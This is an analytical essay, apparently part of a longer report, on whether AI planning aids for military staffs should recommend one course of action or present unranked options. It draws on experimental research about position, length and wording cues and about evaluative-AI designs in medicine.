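The value of a recommendation depends on how often it is right, because a wrong one leads officers to choose worse than they would without it. Suppose, for illustration, that officers choose the best option 80 per cent of the time without a recommendation, 90 per cent of the time with a correct one and 50 per cent of the time with a wrong one. A correct recommendation then raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, while a wrong one lowers it by 30.

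Call the gain G, the loss L and the machine's reliability r. Recommending breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

r × G = (1 − r) × L, which gives r = L ÷ (G + L).

If a correct recommendation raises the officers' accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, the machine must be right more than 75 per cent of the time (30 ÷ 40) to improve their accuracy overall. A machine that is right 60 per cent of the time would reduce the share of correct decisions from 80 to 74 per cent, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 86 per cent.

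The results of Parasuraman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the break-even point for real people. If participants did as well on the imperfect aid's correct trials as they did with the perfect aid, they must have been right about 69 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong. Correct advice then raises accuracy by about 11 points and wrong advice lowers it by about 15, so the aid breaks even when it is right about 58 per cent of the time. That threshold is low, but the task had simple rules and a button for checking the answer, and participants had already practised without the aid.

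The bar rises quickly under other assumptions, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | Correct without a recommendation | Correct when it is right | Correct when it is wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 80% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| An unranked list already helps the officers | 85% | 90% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Officers stop checking the advice | 80% | 90% | 20% | about 86% |

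The middle row matters most for the dispute about unranked lists. Experiments usually compare a recommendation with no help at all, but a designer who withholds the ranking still gives the staff the options. If those options are good, the list alone provides part of the benefit, so a recommendation adds less.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who missed the northern route in the second problem lost eight minutes, but pilots who accepted the eastern route in the third could have flown into a severe thunderstorm. If each mistake that bad advice causes does five times as much damage as one that good advice prevents, the machine in the basic example must be right about 94 per cent of the time.

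### What better machines change

The studies of the flight planner and the targeting aids are out of date as descriptions of machines. The planner ran on a Macintosh and could not account for a forecast being wrong, which a current language model can do. Its failure in the third problem is therefore weak evidence of how often a modern system would propose a bad route. The lasting evidence is that the pilots judged a finished proposal differently from a route they had to build.

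Better models raise r, and in the basic example a recommendation is the better choice whenever r is above 75 per cent. But better models can also make people less careful. Suppose a machine's reliability improves from 80 to 95 per cent, and officers respond by checking less, so that they catch only 20 per cent of its errors instead of 50. They would be right 86.5 per cent of the time, up from 82, but when the machine was wrong, four officers in five would follow it, up from half.

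A machine's average reliability can also mislead a designer about how it performs on particular problems. Suppose nine problems in ten are routine and the machine is right on 98 per cent of those, but on only 68 per cent of the unusual ones. Its overall reliability is 95 per cent, far above the break-even of 75, but on the unusual problems it falls below break-even and its recommendations make the officers perform worse. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, say this kind of weakness arises because designers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use a system. A language model's designers do not have to write a rule for each situation, but they still cannot test it on every war, and an enemy has good reason to create situations that nobody tested.

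A designer might therefore want the machine to make recommendations on routine problems but not on unusual ones. Layton and colleagues similarly proposed an alert that would warn the pilot about a route close to a developing storm or stop the computer from showing it. This works only as far as the machine can detect when its recommendations are doubtful. In the third flight-planning problem it could not, because it did not account for possible errors in the forecast.

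A more basic difficulty with applying the break-even formula to military plans is that nobody can observe r directly. In the targeting task, fixed rules determined the correct answer to every trial, but a commander carries out one course of action and never learns how the others would have gone. A poor plan can also succeed by luck. Developers can score a model against expert opinion or a simulation, but the score then measures agreement with the experts or the simulation. A claim that a model is reliable enough to recommend courses of action uses that agreement as a substitute for r.

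### What withholding the ranking throws away

The strongest objection to unranked lists is that they discard useful information. If a machine can predict, even imperfectly, which of five courses is most likely to work, a list in random order hides that prediction from the people who need it. A perfectly rational commander could never do worse by seeing the ranking, because they would give it exactly the weight it deserved. The case for hiding it depends entirely on real people giving it too much or too little weight.

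A ranking matters more when the options differ widely in quality. If two drafts are good and three would lead to disaster, leaving out the ranking could be reckless, but little is lost if all five are about equally good. Better models could make ranking more or less valuable, since they may rank more accurately but may also produce fewer bad drafts.

Part of a ranking is a value judgement, and less is lost by withholding that part. In the fourth flight-planning problem, the northern route past a storm saved about 2 per cent of the fuel and three minutes, while the southern route gave more protection if the storm grew or drifted. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, and the experimenters saw no objective way to say who was right. Ranking the northern route first would have required a judgement about how much fuel the extra safety was worth. A computer could instead report the fuel,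 time and distance from the storm for both routes and leave the pilot to weigh them. For a staff, the commander's approved criteria are supposed to settle how such factors are weighed before anyone ranks a course of action.

The officers can also rank the options before they see the machine's ranking. Suppose a staff choosing between two courses is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 62 per cent of cases, and when they agree they will be right about nine times in ten. If the officers re-examine the other 38 per cent and get 75 per cent of them right, their overall accuracy rises to about 85 per cent, better than either the staff or the machine alone.

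The figures are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that officers and language models judge independently, because they may have learned from the same manuals and histories. But the calculation shows why the timing of a ranking can matter as much as whether officers see it at all. If officers read the machine's ranking before making their own judgment, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

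## How order, length and wording suggest a preferred option

Officers who rank the options before seeing the machine's ranking can use it to check their own. An unranked option set keeps the officers' ranking independent only if they do not infer an order of preference that nobody has stated. Such an order is an implied ranking. Readers may infer it from ranking cues, which are features of presentation such as an option's position, length, wording or name.

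There is strong evidence that people respond to an option's position, good evidence that they respond to its length and to confident wording, and almost no evidence that they respond to its name. This evidence comes from studies of web searchers, voters and people judging quiz answers, so applying it to officers choosing a course of action takes some inference.

### Position in search results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked college students' eye movements as they used Google. The students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when their short descriptions were less relevant. When the experimenters made the results worse, the students examined them more closely but still succeeded less often.

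*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives more figures, apparently from the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Students at Cornell University answered ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. A program between their browsers and Google left the results unchanged, swapped the top two or reversed the order of the whole page. The eye tracker worked for only 16 students, and no participant suspected tampering.

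The students who saw the normal order clicked, on average, at position 2.66, while those who saw the reversed order averaged 4.03. The second group had noticed that something was wrong with the top results and moved down the page, but if they had picked the same links as the first group on a page of ten, their average would have been about 8.3.

Students favoured the first link partly because they did not read the whole page. In an earlier phase with the results in their normal order, those who clicked the first link had looked at the second description only 57 per cent of the time and the third only 30 per cent. That matters less for a staff, which will read all four of its courses of action. But the students looked at the first two descriptions about equally often and still clicked the first far more. Joachims and colleagues think this was partly because students trusted Google to put the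 best result on top, and an officer could trust a planning aid in the same way.

Two other teams also reversed the order of the results. For *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (2008), Keane, O'Brien and Smyth had 30 science students in Dublin answer computing questions on an imitation of Google. For *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Cornell experiment in 2016 with 25 German students. The table gives the share of first clicks that went to the result Google ranked best.

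| Where Google's best result appeared | Keane and colleagues | Schultheiß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | about 80% |
| Second | not tested | about 55% |
| Last | 10% | about 50% |

In Dublin, the result that Google ranked tenth received 2 per cent of first clicks when it was at the bottom of the page and 41 per cent when it was at the top. Position influenced the German students less, and relevance affected their clicks more than position did. Many of them were studying library and information management, which may have taught them to search well. They also had to rate the relevance of all ten results after each task, which gave them a reason to read the page carefully. If the rating task explains the difference, asking officers to score every plan could reduce the first plan's advantage, though Schultheiß and colleagues did not test this.

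Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer for the result they needed, and found it less often, when it was low on the page.

### The order of the evidence

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments in 2015 on whether the order of search results could change votes. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the U.S. Senate. In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew. They read short biographies, stated a preference, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then chose again.

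Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard at the top, another saw those favouring Abbott at the top, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. To disguise the slant, the experimenters moved one page favouring the other candidate into third place.

Before the search, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two slanted groups supported whichever candidate the order favoured. Afterwards, 961 did. Support rose from 50 to 69 per cent, which is a relative increase of 37.1 per cent and a large change for a few minutes' reading.

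The effect was smaller when people knew the candidates. In India, 2,150 undecided voters did a similar search during the 2014 national election, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6 per cent. In the American experiment, the increase was about half as large among people who said they knew the Australian candidates well. An officer who knows the ground and the enemy may be similarly hard to influence, but a plan that a model has just drafted is new to everyone who reads it.

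Repetition seems to strengthen the effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports an experiment in which support for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3 per cent after one slanted search and by 22.6 per cent after three. A staff that asks the same model for several rounds of drafts could get the same slant each time.

These experiments are less like an unranked list of plans than they first appear, because the experimenters varied the order of the material about the candidates. They balanced the order of the two names and did not rank the candidates by merit. In planning, the closest equivalent is the order of the arguments for and against each course of action, or of the reports attached to it. A model could list four plans in random order and still favor one over another by opening one description with its advantages and the other with its risks.

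### Lists that claim no ranking

A list of options marked "unranked" is more like a ballot than a page of search results. People who use a search engine expect the best results first, and they are usually right. An officer has no such reason to trust the order of an unranked list, and few voters can believe that election officials list the best candidate first.

Being first helps on a ballot too. Epstein and Robertson cite seven studies in which candidates received more votes when their names came first, including an experiment in which the gain was 15 per cent. Trust in whoever made the list cannot easily explain this. However, a voter may know only a minor candidate's name, whereas officers have a whole plan to judge, so the order of the options could well affect them less.

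Keane and colleagues suggest that order may also matter because people "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Someone who reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable plan will favour early plans without believing that anyone has ranked them. Keane and colleagues cite earlier work in which people favoured the top results even in a plain text list that did not look like a search page.

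The same earlier work found that a very good result did better when it came before many irrelevant ones than when it followed other fairly good ones. This is a problem for planners because every plan that survives screening is at least fairly good. If an excellent plan is listed third, an officer who settles for the first acceptable plan may never seriously consider it. The requirement to compare every course against the same criteria guards against this, provided officers actually do it.

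An option can also benefit from being listed last. Epstein and Robertson cite research showing that people remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. Staffs present their courses of action aloud at the decision briefing, so the commander may remember the last one best.

### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested length and wording together. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They had prompted the model to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and they also varied the length of its responses. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer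 and a statement of confidence in it, in about nine words.

People trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues in effect picked one right and one wrong answer at random and checked how often a person had more confidence in the right one. The rate was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare answers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The statistical analysis favoured no real difference between long explanations and bare answers.

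The models' own probabilities were much more informative, but their prose did not convey that information. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, people preferred the right answer in about 60 per cent of such pairs, while the model assigned a higher probability to the right one in 75 to 78 per cent.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, so that it sounded unsure when the probability was low. In these cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. However, a person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which other answer is right, and people did no better than before when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

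The experiments used older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers may well still take length as a sign of knowledge. The readers' expertise could make more difference. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and on the multiple-choice questions they went along with the model 82 per cent of the time. A logistics officer reading a long passage about fuel can check whether the figures are plausible.

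The participants also judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between several. Officers who see four plans side by side might find the longest one more convincing, or the contrast might make them suspicious of it. A plan that inspires more confidence will probably be chosen more often, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test this.

### How a draft carries a preference

Suppose an officer asks a model for three ways to cross a river and tells it not to recommend one. The model begins with "Decisive Thrust" and describes it in 180 words, mentioning the risk to the bridges in the middle of a long sentence. "Northern Alternative" gets 90 words and ends with a warning about fuel. "Limited Hold" gets 60 words and opens with "if the main effort proves impossible". The model gives no scores, but most readers would guess that the first plan is the preferred option.

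In this invented draft, officers judge the other plans against the first, which is a form of anchoring. The first plan's detail also makes it look better prepared. A risk in the middle of a paragraph is easier to overlook than one at the end. The names suggest a preference before officers read the descriptions, because "decisive" implies success and "alternative" implies that the main plan is something else. The claim about names rests on common sense rather than experiment, since the studies of position and length did not vary the names.

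The officer might be right to read a preference into the draft. A cue is informative if it changes with the model's assessment of the plans, and accidental otherwise. The model may have written most about the thrust because it rated that plan highly. Or it may have put the thrust first because direct attacks usually come first in the military texts it learned from, and then kept the third plan short because the answer was already long. Models choose each word based on the words before it, so the later plans also take shape partly by contrast with the first.

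A developer can test which explanation is right by first requesting the same three plans 20 times. If the thrust comes first in 18 drafts, the order is unlikely to be chance. The developer can then change the facts so that the thrust becomes a bad idea, for example by saying the river has flooded. If the model still lists the thrust first, the order is probably a habit. If the thrust moves down the list, the order reflects some of the model's judgment. The developer can also ask separately for an explicit ranking and compare it with the order in the drafts.

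An officer with a single draft cannot do any of this, and informative and accidental cues look the same on the page. Ignoring them all loses a little useful advice, but an officer who follows them may mistake a writing habit for military judgment. Even an informative cue, such as a more polished plan, can mislead if the assessment behind it is wrong.

### Testing for a position effect

A simple experiment can test whether officers favour the first plan on a list. The experimenter gives 60 officers the same three equally sound plans, in a separate random order for each officer. If position makes no difference, about 20 should choose whichever plan they saw first. If 27 did so, the share would be 45 per cent instead of the expected 33.3.

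The usual test compares this gap with the variation that chance would produce. If p is the observed share, p₀ the expected share and n the number of officers, then

z = (p − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n).

The gap is 0.117, and chance typically moves the share by about 0.061, so z is about 1.9. This is just below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would reach or exceed, in either direction, about one time in 20. If 108 of 240 officers choose the first plan, the share is still 45 per cent, but z is about 3.8, and chance would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 8,000 experiments.

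The preference is equally strong in both cases, and only the amount of evidence differs. The smaller experiment therefore does not show that officers ignore position. If the true share were 45 per cent, an experimenter would need about 130 officers for a four-in-five chance of detecting the preference. With 60 officers, the chance is about even.

Random ordering lets this test separate the effect of position from the quality of the plans. If every officer prefers the northern plan, it will still come first on only about a third of the lists, so the first position will get about a third of the choices. A higher share therefore suggests that position influenced the officers. The plans do not have to be equally good, but the test is more sensitive when they are close in quality, because an officer who sees one plan as far better will choose it wherever it appears.

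The share also gives a rough estimate of how many officers the position swayed. If some officers always take the first plan and the rest choose evenly among all three, 17.5 per cent, or about one in six, must always take the first to bring its share up to 45 per cent. The real pattern is probably less tidy, with many officers leaning slightly towards the first plan.

The test also has several blind spots:

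- It does not explain the preference. Trust in the aid, satisficing and fatigue could all produce the same 45 per cent.
- It can miss effects that cancel out. If some officers favour the first plan and others avoid it, the share may stay at a third.
- It counts only the first place, so it would not show whether the last plan also gained at the expense of the middle one.
- It assumes that officers choose independently. If the 240 officers worked in staffs of four and each staff agreed on one plan, there would be only 60 separate choices, and z would fall back to 1.9.
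- It covers position alone. To study length and wording as well, the experimenter would have to vary them separately, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

The test also does not show that anyone made a bad decision. Preferring the first of three equally sound plans does no harm, but harm arises when the plans differ in ways that officers would have noticed if they had read the list in another order.

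### Removing the cues

Randomising the order stops the same plan from always benefiting, but people still favour whichever plan comes first. In the invented experiment, if every officer saw the same list, the first plan would get 45 per cent of the choices and the other two 27.5 per cent each. A new random order for each officer would give each plan about a third. A commander who reads only one list gets no such averaging, so which plan has the advantage is a matter of luck.

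A staff can offset the effect of order better than a lone commander because it has several readers. Three plans can appear in six different orders, so six officers could each read them in a different order, rank them alone and then combine their rankings. Keane and colleagues used a similar method for another purpose when they gave 14 students search results, each in a different random order, and asked them to rank each list. The average ranking closely matched Google's. Individual students may still have favoured whatever they saw first, but the different orders would have evened that out in the average.

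When officers see the plans in different orders, each plan must keep the same label in every copy. If "Course 1" just means the first plan on the page, officers will use it for different plans and won't be able to discuss them properly. Numbers and letters suggest an order, and colours can carry other meanings, since red commonly stands for the enemy on military maps. Dull, unrelated names, such as those of trees, would probably work.

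To address the next cue, length, the aid could fill in the same headings for every plan, such as concept, forces, time, supplies and main risks, with a word limit for each. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their judgment, which suggests that readers would lose little. But those explanations were for quiz answers, and some plans need more space than others to explain their risks. A crossing that depends on three bridges, a tide table and an ally's permission needs more than a march along a good road. A strict limit could hide a problem that the staff needs to see. A better rule would fix the headings and their order but let the risk section be as long as necessary.

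Wording is harder to neutralise, because removing every expression of doubt would also remove information that helped people judge the models' answers. But using "sure" for one plan and "not sure" for another effectively ranks them. A designer can partly avoid this by attaching the doubt to a fact instead of the plan. For example, the aid could display "The fuel estimate depends on a road that nobody has surveyed", which the staff can check, instead of "this plan is less certain to succeed", which steers them towards another plan.

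Warnings reduce the effect of a biased order but do not remove it. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the voting experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), with 3,600 people and the 2015 British election. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 per cent. A banner stating that the order was biased, and towards whom, reduced the rise to 22.1 per cent. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8 per cent. Only alternating the pages, one for each candidate in turn, removed the effect.

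Those banners named the candidate who was benefiting. An aid's designer often could not do that, because nobody would know which plan an accidental cue was helping. The designer could only add a general notice, such as "these plans are in random order". Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment on health information in which general warnings did little unless clear facts came with them. A notice of random order might correct an officer who thinks the aid lists the best plan first, but it would not stop anyone from satisficing.

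Alternation has a rough equivalent in planning. The aid could take the criteria one by one, giving the fuel needs of all the plans, then the time each requires, then the expected casualties, with a different plan leading each time. The first few minutes would then not be spent on a single plan. But the staff would find it harder to picture each operation as a whole, so it would still need the full descriptions for its war game.

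### Hidden and stated rankings

Hiding a ranking may be worse than stating one. If an aid recommends the second plan because it uses the least fuel, the logistics officer can check the figure and disagree. But when the plan merely looks more thorough, the officers have no claim to dispute and may not know that anything has influenced them. The voting experiments support this worry. No participant in the third of Epstein and Robertson's experiments showed awareness of the slanted order, nor did 99.5 per cent of those in India.

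In the British election experiment without a warning, noticing the bias did not protect people. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9 per cent among those who commented on the bias and by 36.8 per cent among the rest. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* suggests that people may trust computer output too much, but says the reason is unclear. The experimenters could not choose who noticed the bias, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among people who saw the simple banner, support rose less for those who noticed the bias (16.7 per cent) than for the others (23.6 per cent).

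The best reply to the case for an explicit recommendation is that stating a ranking does not remove the one implied by order, length and wording. The recommended plan can also come first, run longest and have the most confident wording, so the officer may dispute the stated reason and still be influenced by the presentation. A designer can reduce accidental cues by shuffling the plans and fixing their format, without taking away anything the staff needs. The influence of a recommendation is harder to remove because a recommendation is meant to influence the choice.

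This reply works only if the designer has dealt with the cues. An aid that deletes its scores but keeps the model's own order, names and prose may still convey much of the ranking without any of the reasons for it, and the objection seems right about that design. The objection is much weaker against a list that presents the plans in random order and a common format. Even then, the choice of which plans to include can steer the decision, as it did with the options for Afghanistan.

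The staff's duty to recommend a course of action gives some further protection, because the officers have to explain their preference. If they prefer a plan because "it was the most complete", a colleague can point out that the aid may just have written more about it. The protection is incomplete, since people are good at finding respectable reasons for a choice they have already made. It is stronger when the staff writes down its criteria before opening the list.

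## Decision aids that offer candidates without recommending one

Listing plans in random order and a common format may keep officers from inferring a ranking, but it does not help them judge the plans. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an aid that would, called evaluative AI, in which the machine presents evidence for and against each possible answer and the person decides. Researchers have since tested versions of it on members of the public, and related designs on doctors. None of the experiments below involved a military staff, so applying their results to planning is an inference.

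### The case for withholding a recommendation

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the points for and against it. At a talk attended by more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. This result shows only which invented character the audience liked more, and Miller himself expects people to dislike the extra work Prudence makes for them.

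He begins by observing that people often ignore a machine's good recommendations and accept its bad ones, although designers assumed they would consider each recommendation and follow it when it was sound. Adding explanations has helped less than designers hoped, partly because many users pay them little attention. An explanation also supports only the machine's choice, so a user who prefers another option learns little about that option's merits.

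A recommendation also changes the question the user is trying to answer. A doctor who has just read "melanoma" on a screen starts asking whether to believe the machine instead of what is wrong with the patient. Miller wants the aid to help users answer the original question. He draws on research that found experts make decisions by using intuition to pick out a few likely explanations and then examining them one by one. Good experts look for evidence against an explanation as well as for it.

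The case for offering options without a recommendation is strongest when the user knows something the machine does not. Suppose an officer has heard that an ally will probably refuse to let troops cross its territory. If the aid has listed the evidence for each course of action separately, the officer can see which course the news weakens and how much support that course had beforehand. A bare recommendation combines all the evidence, so the officer cannot easily tell whether one more fact should overturn it.

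One study that Miller cites complicates the case for an open list. Trainee anaesthetists who fixed on one explanation did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every explanation did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A staff might therefore do better to pick a provisional favourite and try hard to discredit it than to treat four courses as equal.

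### One diagnosis, step by step

Miller's example is an aid for diagnosing skin lesions. A doctor has a photograph of a lesion and some facts about the patient, and there are seven possible diagnoses.

1. The aid picks out the three likeliest diagnoses, which are melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, without saying which of them it thinks most likely.
2. The doctor chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
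3. The aid shows the evidence on both sides. The lesion's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and the fact that it sometimes bleeds all support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.
4. The doctor examines the other diagnoses in the same way, adds anything that the aid could not know, and decides.

The aid never recommends a diagnosis, but its first step influences the doctor by removing four diagnoses from view. *Visual Evaluative AI* describes a working tool of this type for images of skin cancer. Users pick a diagnosis and see the evidence for and against it.

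The aid also needs some way to measure evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x,

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)].

Suppose that 40 per cent of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10 per cent of other lesions (invented figures). Bleeding is then four times as common in these carcinomas, so its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. If 15 per cent of the carcinomas itch, compared with 30 per cent of other lesions, itching has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. If the two signs are independent, the doctor can add the weights, and the total of 0.7 moderately favours the diagnosis.

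This addition is a problem for any aid that claims to make no recommendation. If all the diagnoses were equally likely at the start, the machine's own choice is the one with the highest total. Anyone who sees all the weights can recover the recommendation that the designer left out, either by adding them up or by noticing which chart has the most positive bars. This implied ranking is more useful than one inferred from the order or length of the entries, because it comes with reasons that the reader can dispute. Le and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that the model gave weight to dense hair in a photograph and disregards that evidence as irrelevant.

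### Tests on the public

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The experimenters chose 12 houses, six that the model had predicted correctly and six that it had not.

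When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people who saw the evidence for every price. When the model was right, the prediction group disagreed with it 18 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the full-evidence group. People with the full evidence judged their own chances of being right more accurately. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

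This is the best experimental support for evaluative AI, but it depends on a model that was wrong half the time. Withholding the prediction lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, withholding it raised accuracy by up to 21 points, or about 10 if only half the people who avoided the wrong answer found the right one. If those rates stayed the same with a better model, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers once the model's accuracy passed a threshold between 61 and 76 per cent. Many current systems would pass that threshold on routine questions.

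Leaving out the prediction also did not protect people from misleading evidence. In a smaller follow-up in which participants explained their answers, all the evidence on one house supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), a second team found no benefit. The team had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Some worked alone and some saw the model's estimate. People in the evaluative group could click separate buttons for the evidence in favour and the evidence against. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups on average, although the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. The evaluative group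 took 52 seconds per stranger, compared with 41 for those who saw only the model's estimate.

Only 63 per cent of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. Its members also did not seem to think harder about the facts. When they later described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 facts, compared with 3.1 for people who had worked alone. Kornowicz suggests that they had left some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

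Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy scores would not show. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme linked some of them. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

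The recommendation did change how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold with a standard formula,

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts each share into standard units. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence. It was about 1.16 for people without AI and 0.19 lower for those with a recommendation. For someone of average ability on such tests (a sensitivity of 1, which is an assumption), that change would raise the share of real themes accepted from about 25 to 32 per cent, and of false ones from 5 to 7. Letting people explore alternatives alongside the recommendation did not restore the original threshold.

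Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but it is not clearly harmful. People without AI were very strict and must have missed many real themes, so a lower threshold might suit some tasks better. The shift would matter more to an intelligence officer deciding whether a blurred image shows a missile launcher, because a false alarm and a miss have very different consequences. The evidence-only design also lowered the threshold by 0.09, a change that could be due to chance, so the difference between the two designs is fairly small. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gave no protection, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

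### Doctors choosing treatments

Planners choose what to do, so treatment decisions are a better comparison than estimates of house prices. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every combination in advance, without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

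They randomly assigned each physician to one of three types of advice. Everyone also decided one case without help.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The list of options always included the treatment that the other group saw as a recommendation, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of adding alternatives. Decisions made with the list were no better than unaided ones. Decisions made with a single recommendation were better than both, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.14 for the comparison with the list). They were significantly better only than decisions made with the options to avoid. The experiment therefore does not establish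 that a recommendation is better than a list, but it does not support the opposite view either.

It also raises a doubt about the simple break-even calculation for recommendations, which assumes that wrong advice makes people choose worse. This AI's advice was usually not optimal, yet physicians who received a single recommendation did at least as well as those who received none. When the advice was poor, they tended to pick a neighbouring treatment, such as by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so it only suggests an explanation. If they are right, the physicians acted somewhat like a commander who accepts a recommended course with modifications.

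The list did not lead physicians to make the same adjustment. Those who saw it chose one of the listed treatments 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for unaided physicians, and the increase was much the same whether the advice was good or poor. Some found the list confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". That remark suggests the display indicated something about the merit of each option, so the options may not have been strictly unranked. The physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case, and a staff with several hours might make better use of alternatives.

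The same AI also shows how an average can hide weakness on difficult problems. In records of 6,928 earlier patients, its recommendations were associated with better results than the original doctors' decisions. But the advantage disappeared where the plausible treatments varied widely, which is the kind of choice planners would most want help with.

Doctors under greater time pressure also seem to have gained from a recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 emergency and surgical staff on simulated injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than without AI, but they did not improve significantly with the summary alone. However, the two kinds of help did not differ significantly, and neither slowed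 the decisions. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, and some used it as a check.

### An early list of diagnoses

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested a deliberately unranked list of suggested diagnoses. They had 297 general practitioners (family doctors) in England diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short introduction to each patient, then asked for any further information they wanted.

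One group worked without help. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group first gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the diagnoses their questions had not ruled out. Both lists appeared in a new random order for each doctor.

The doctors were right 63 per cent of the time without help, 69 per cent with the early list and 65 per cent with the late one. Only the improvement with the early list was statistically significant, and that list did not make consultations detectably longer. Kostopoulou and colleagues explain that doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds, and these determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. An early list can add a hypothesis in time to influence both.

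The early and late lists differed in content as well as timing, so timing alone may not explain the difference in their effects. The late list was shorter and depended on what each doctor had asked, and it reached doctors who had just committed to an answer. The gap between the two groups was only 4 points, and the plausible ranges for their effects overlap. The trial shows that an early list helped these doctors, but the evidence that it helped more than a late one is weaker.

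The trial provides no evidence on format because no group saw a ranked list or a single suggestion. Kostopoulou and colleagues randomised the order of the diagnoses because they feared that doctors would ignore those near the bottom. In every case in the trial, the right diagnosis was rarer than the main alternative, so a list ordered by frequency would have put the wrong diagnosis above the right one. In ordinary practice the more common diagnosis is usually correct, so ordering by frequency would often help.

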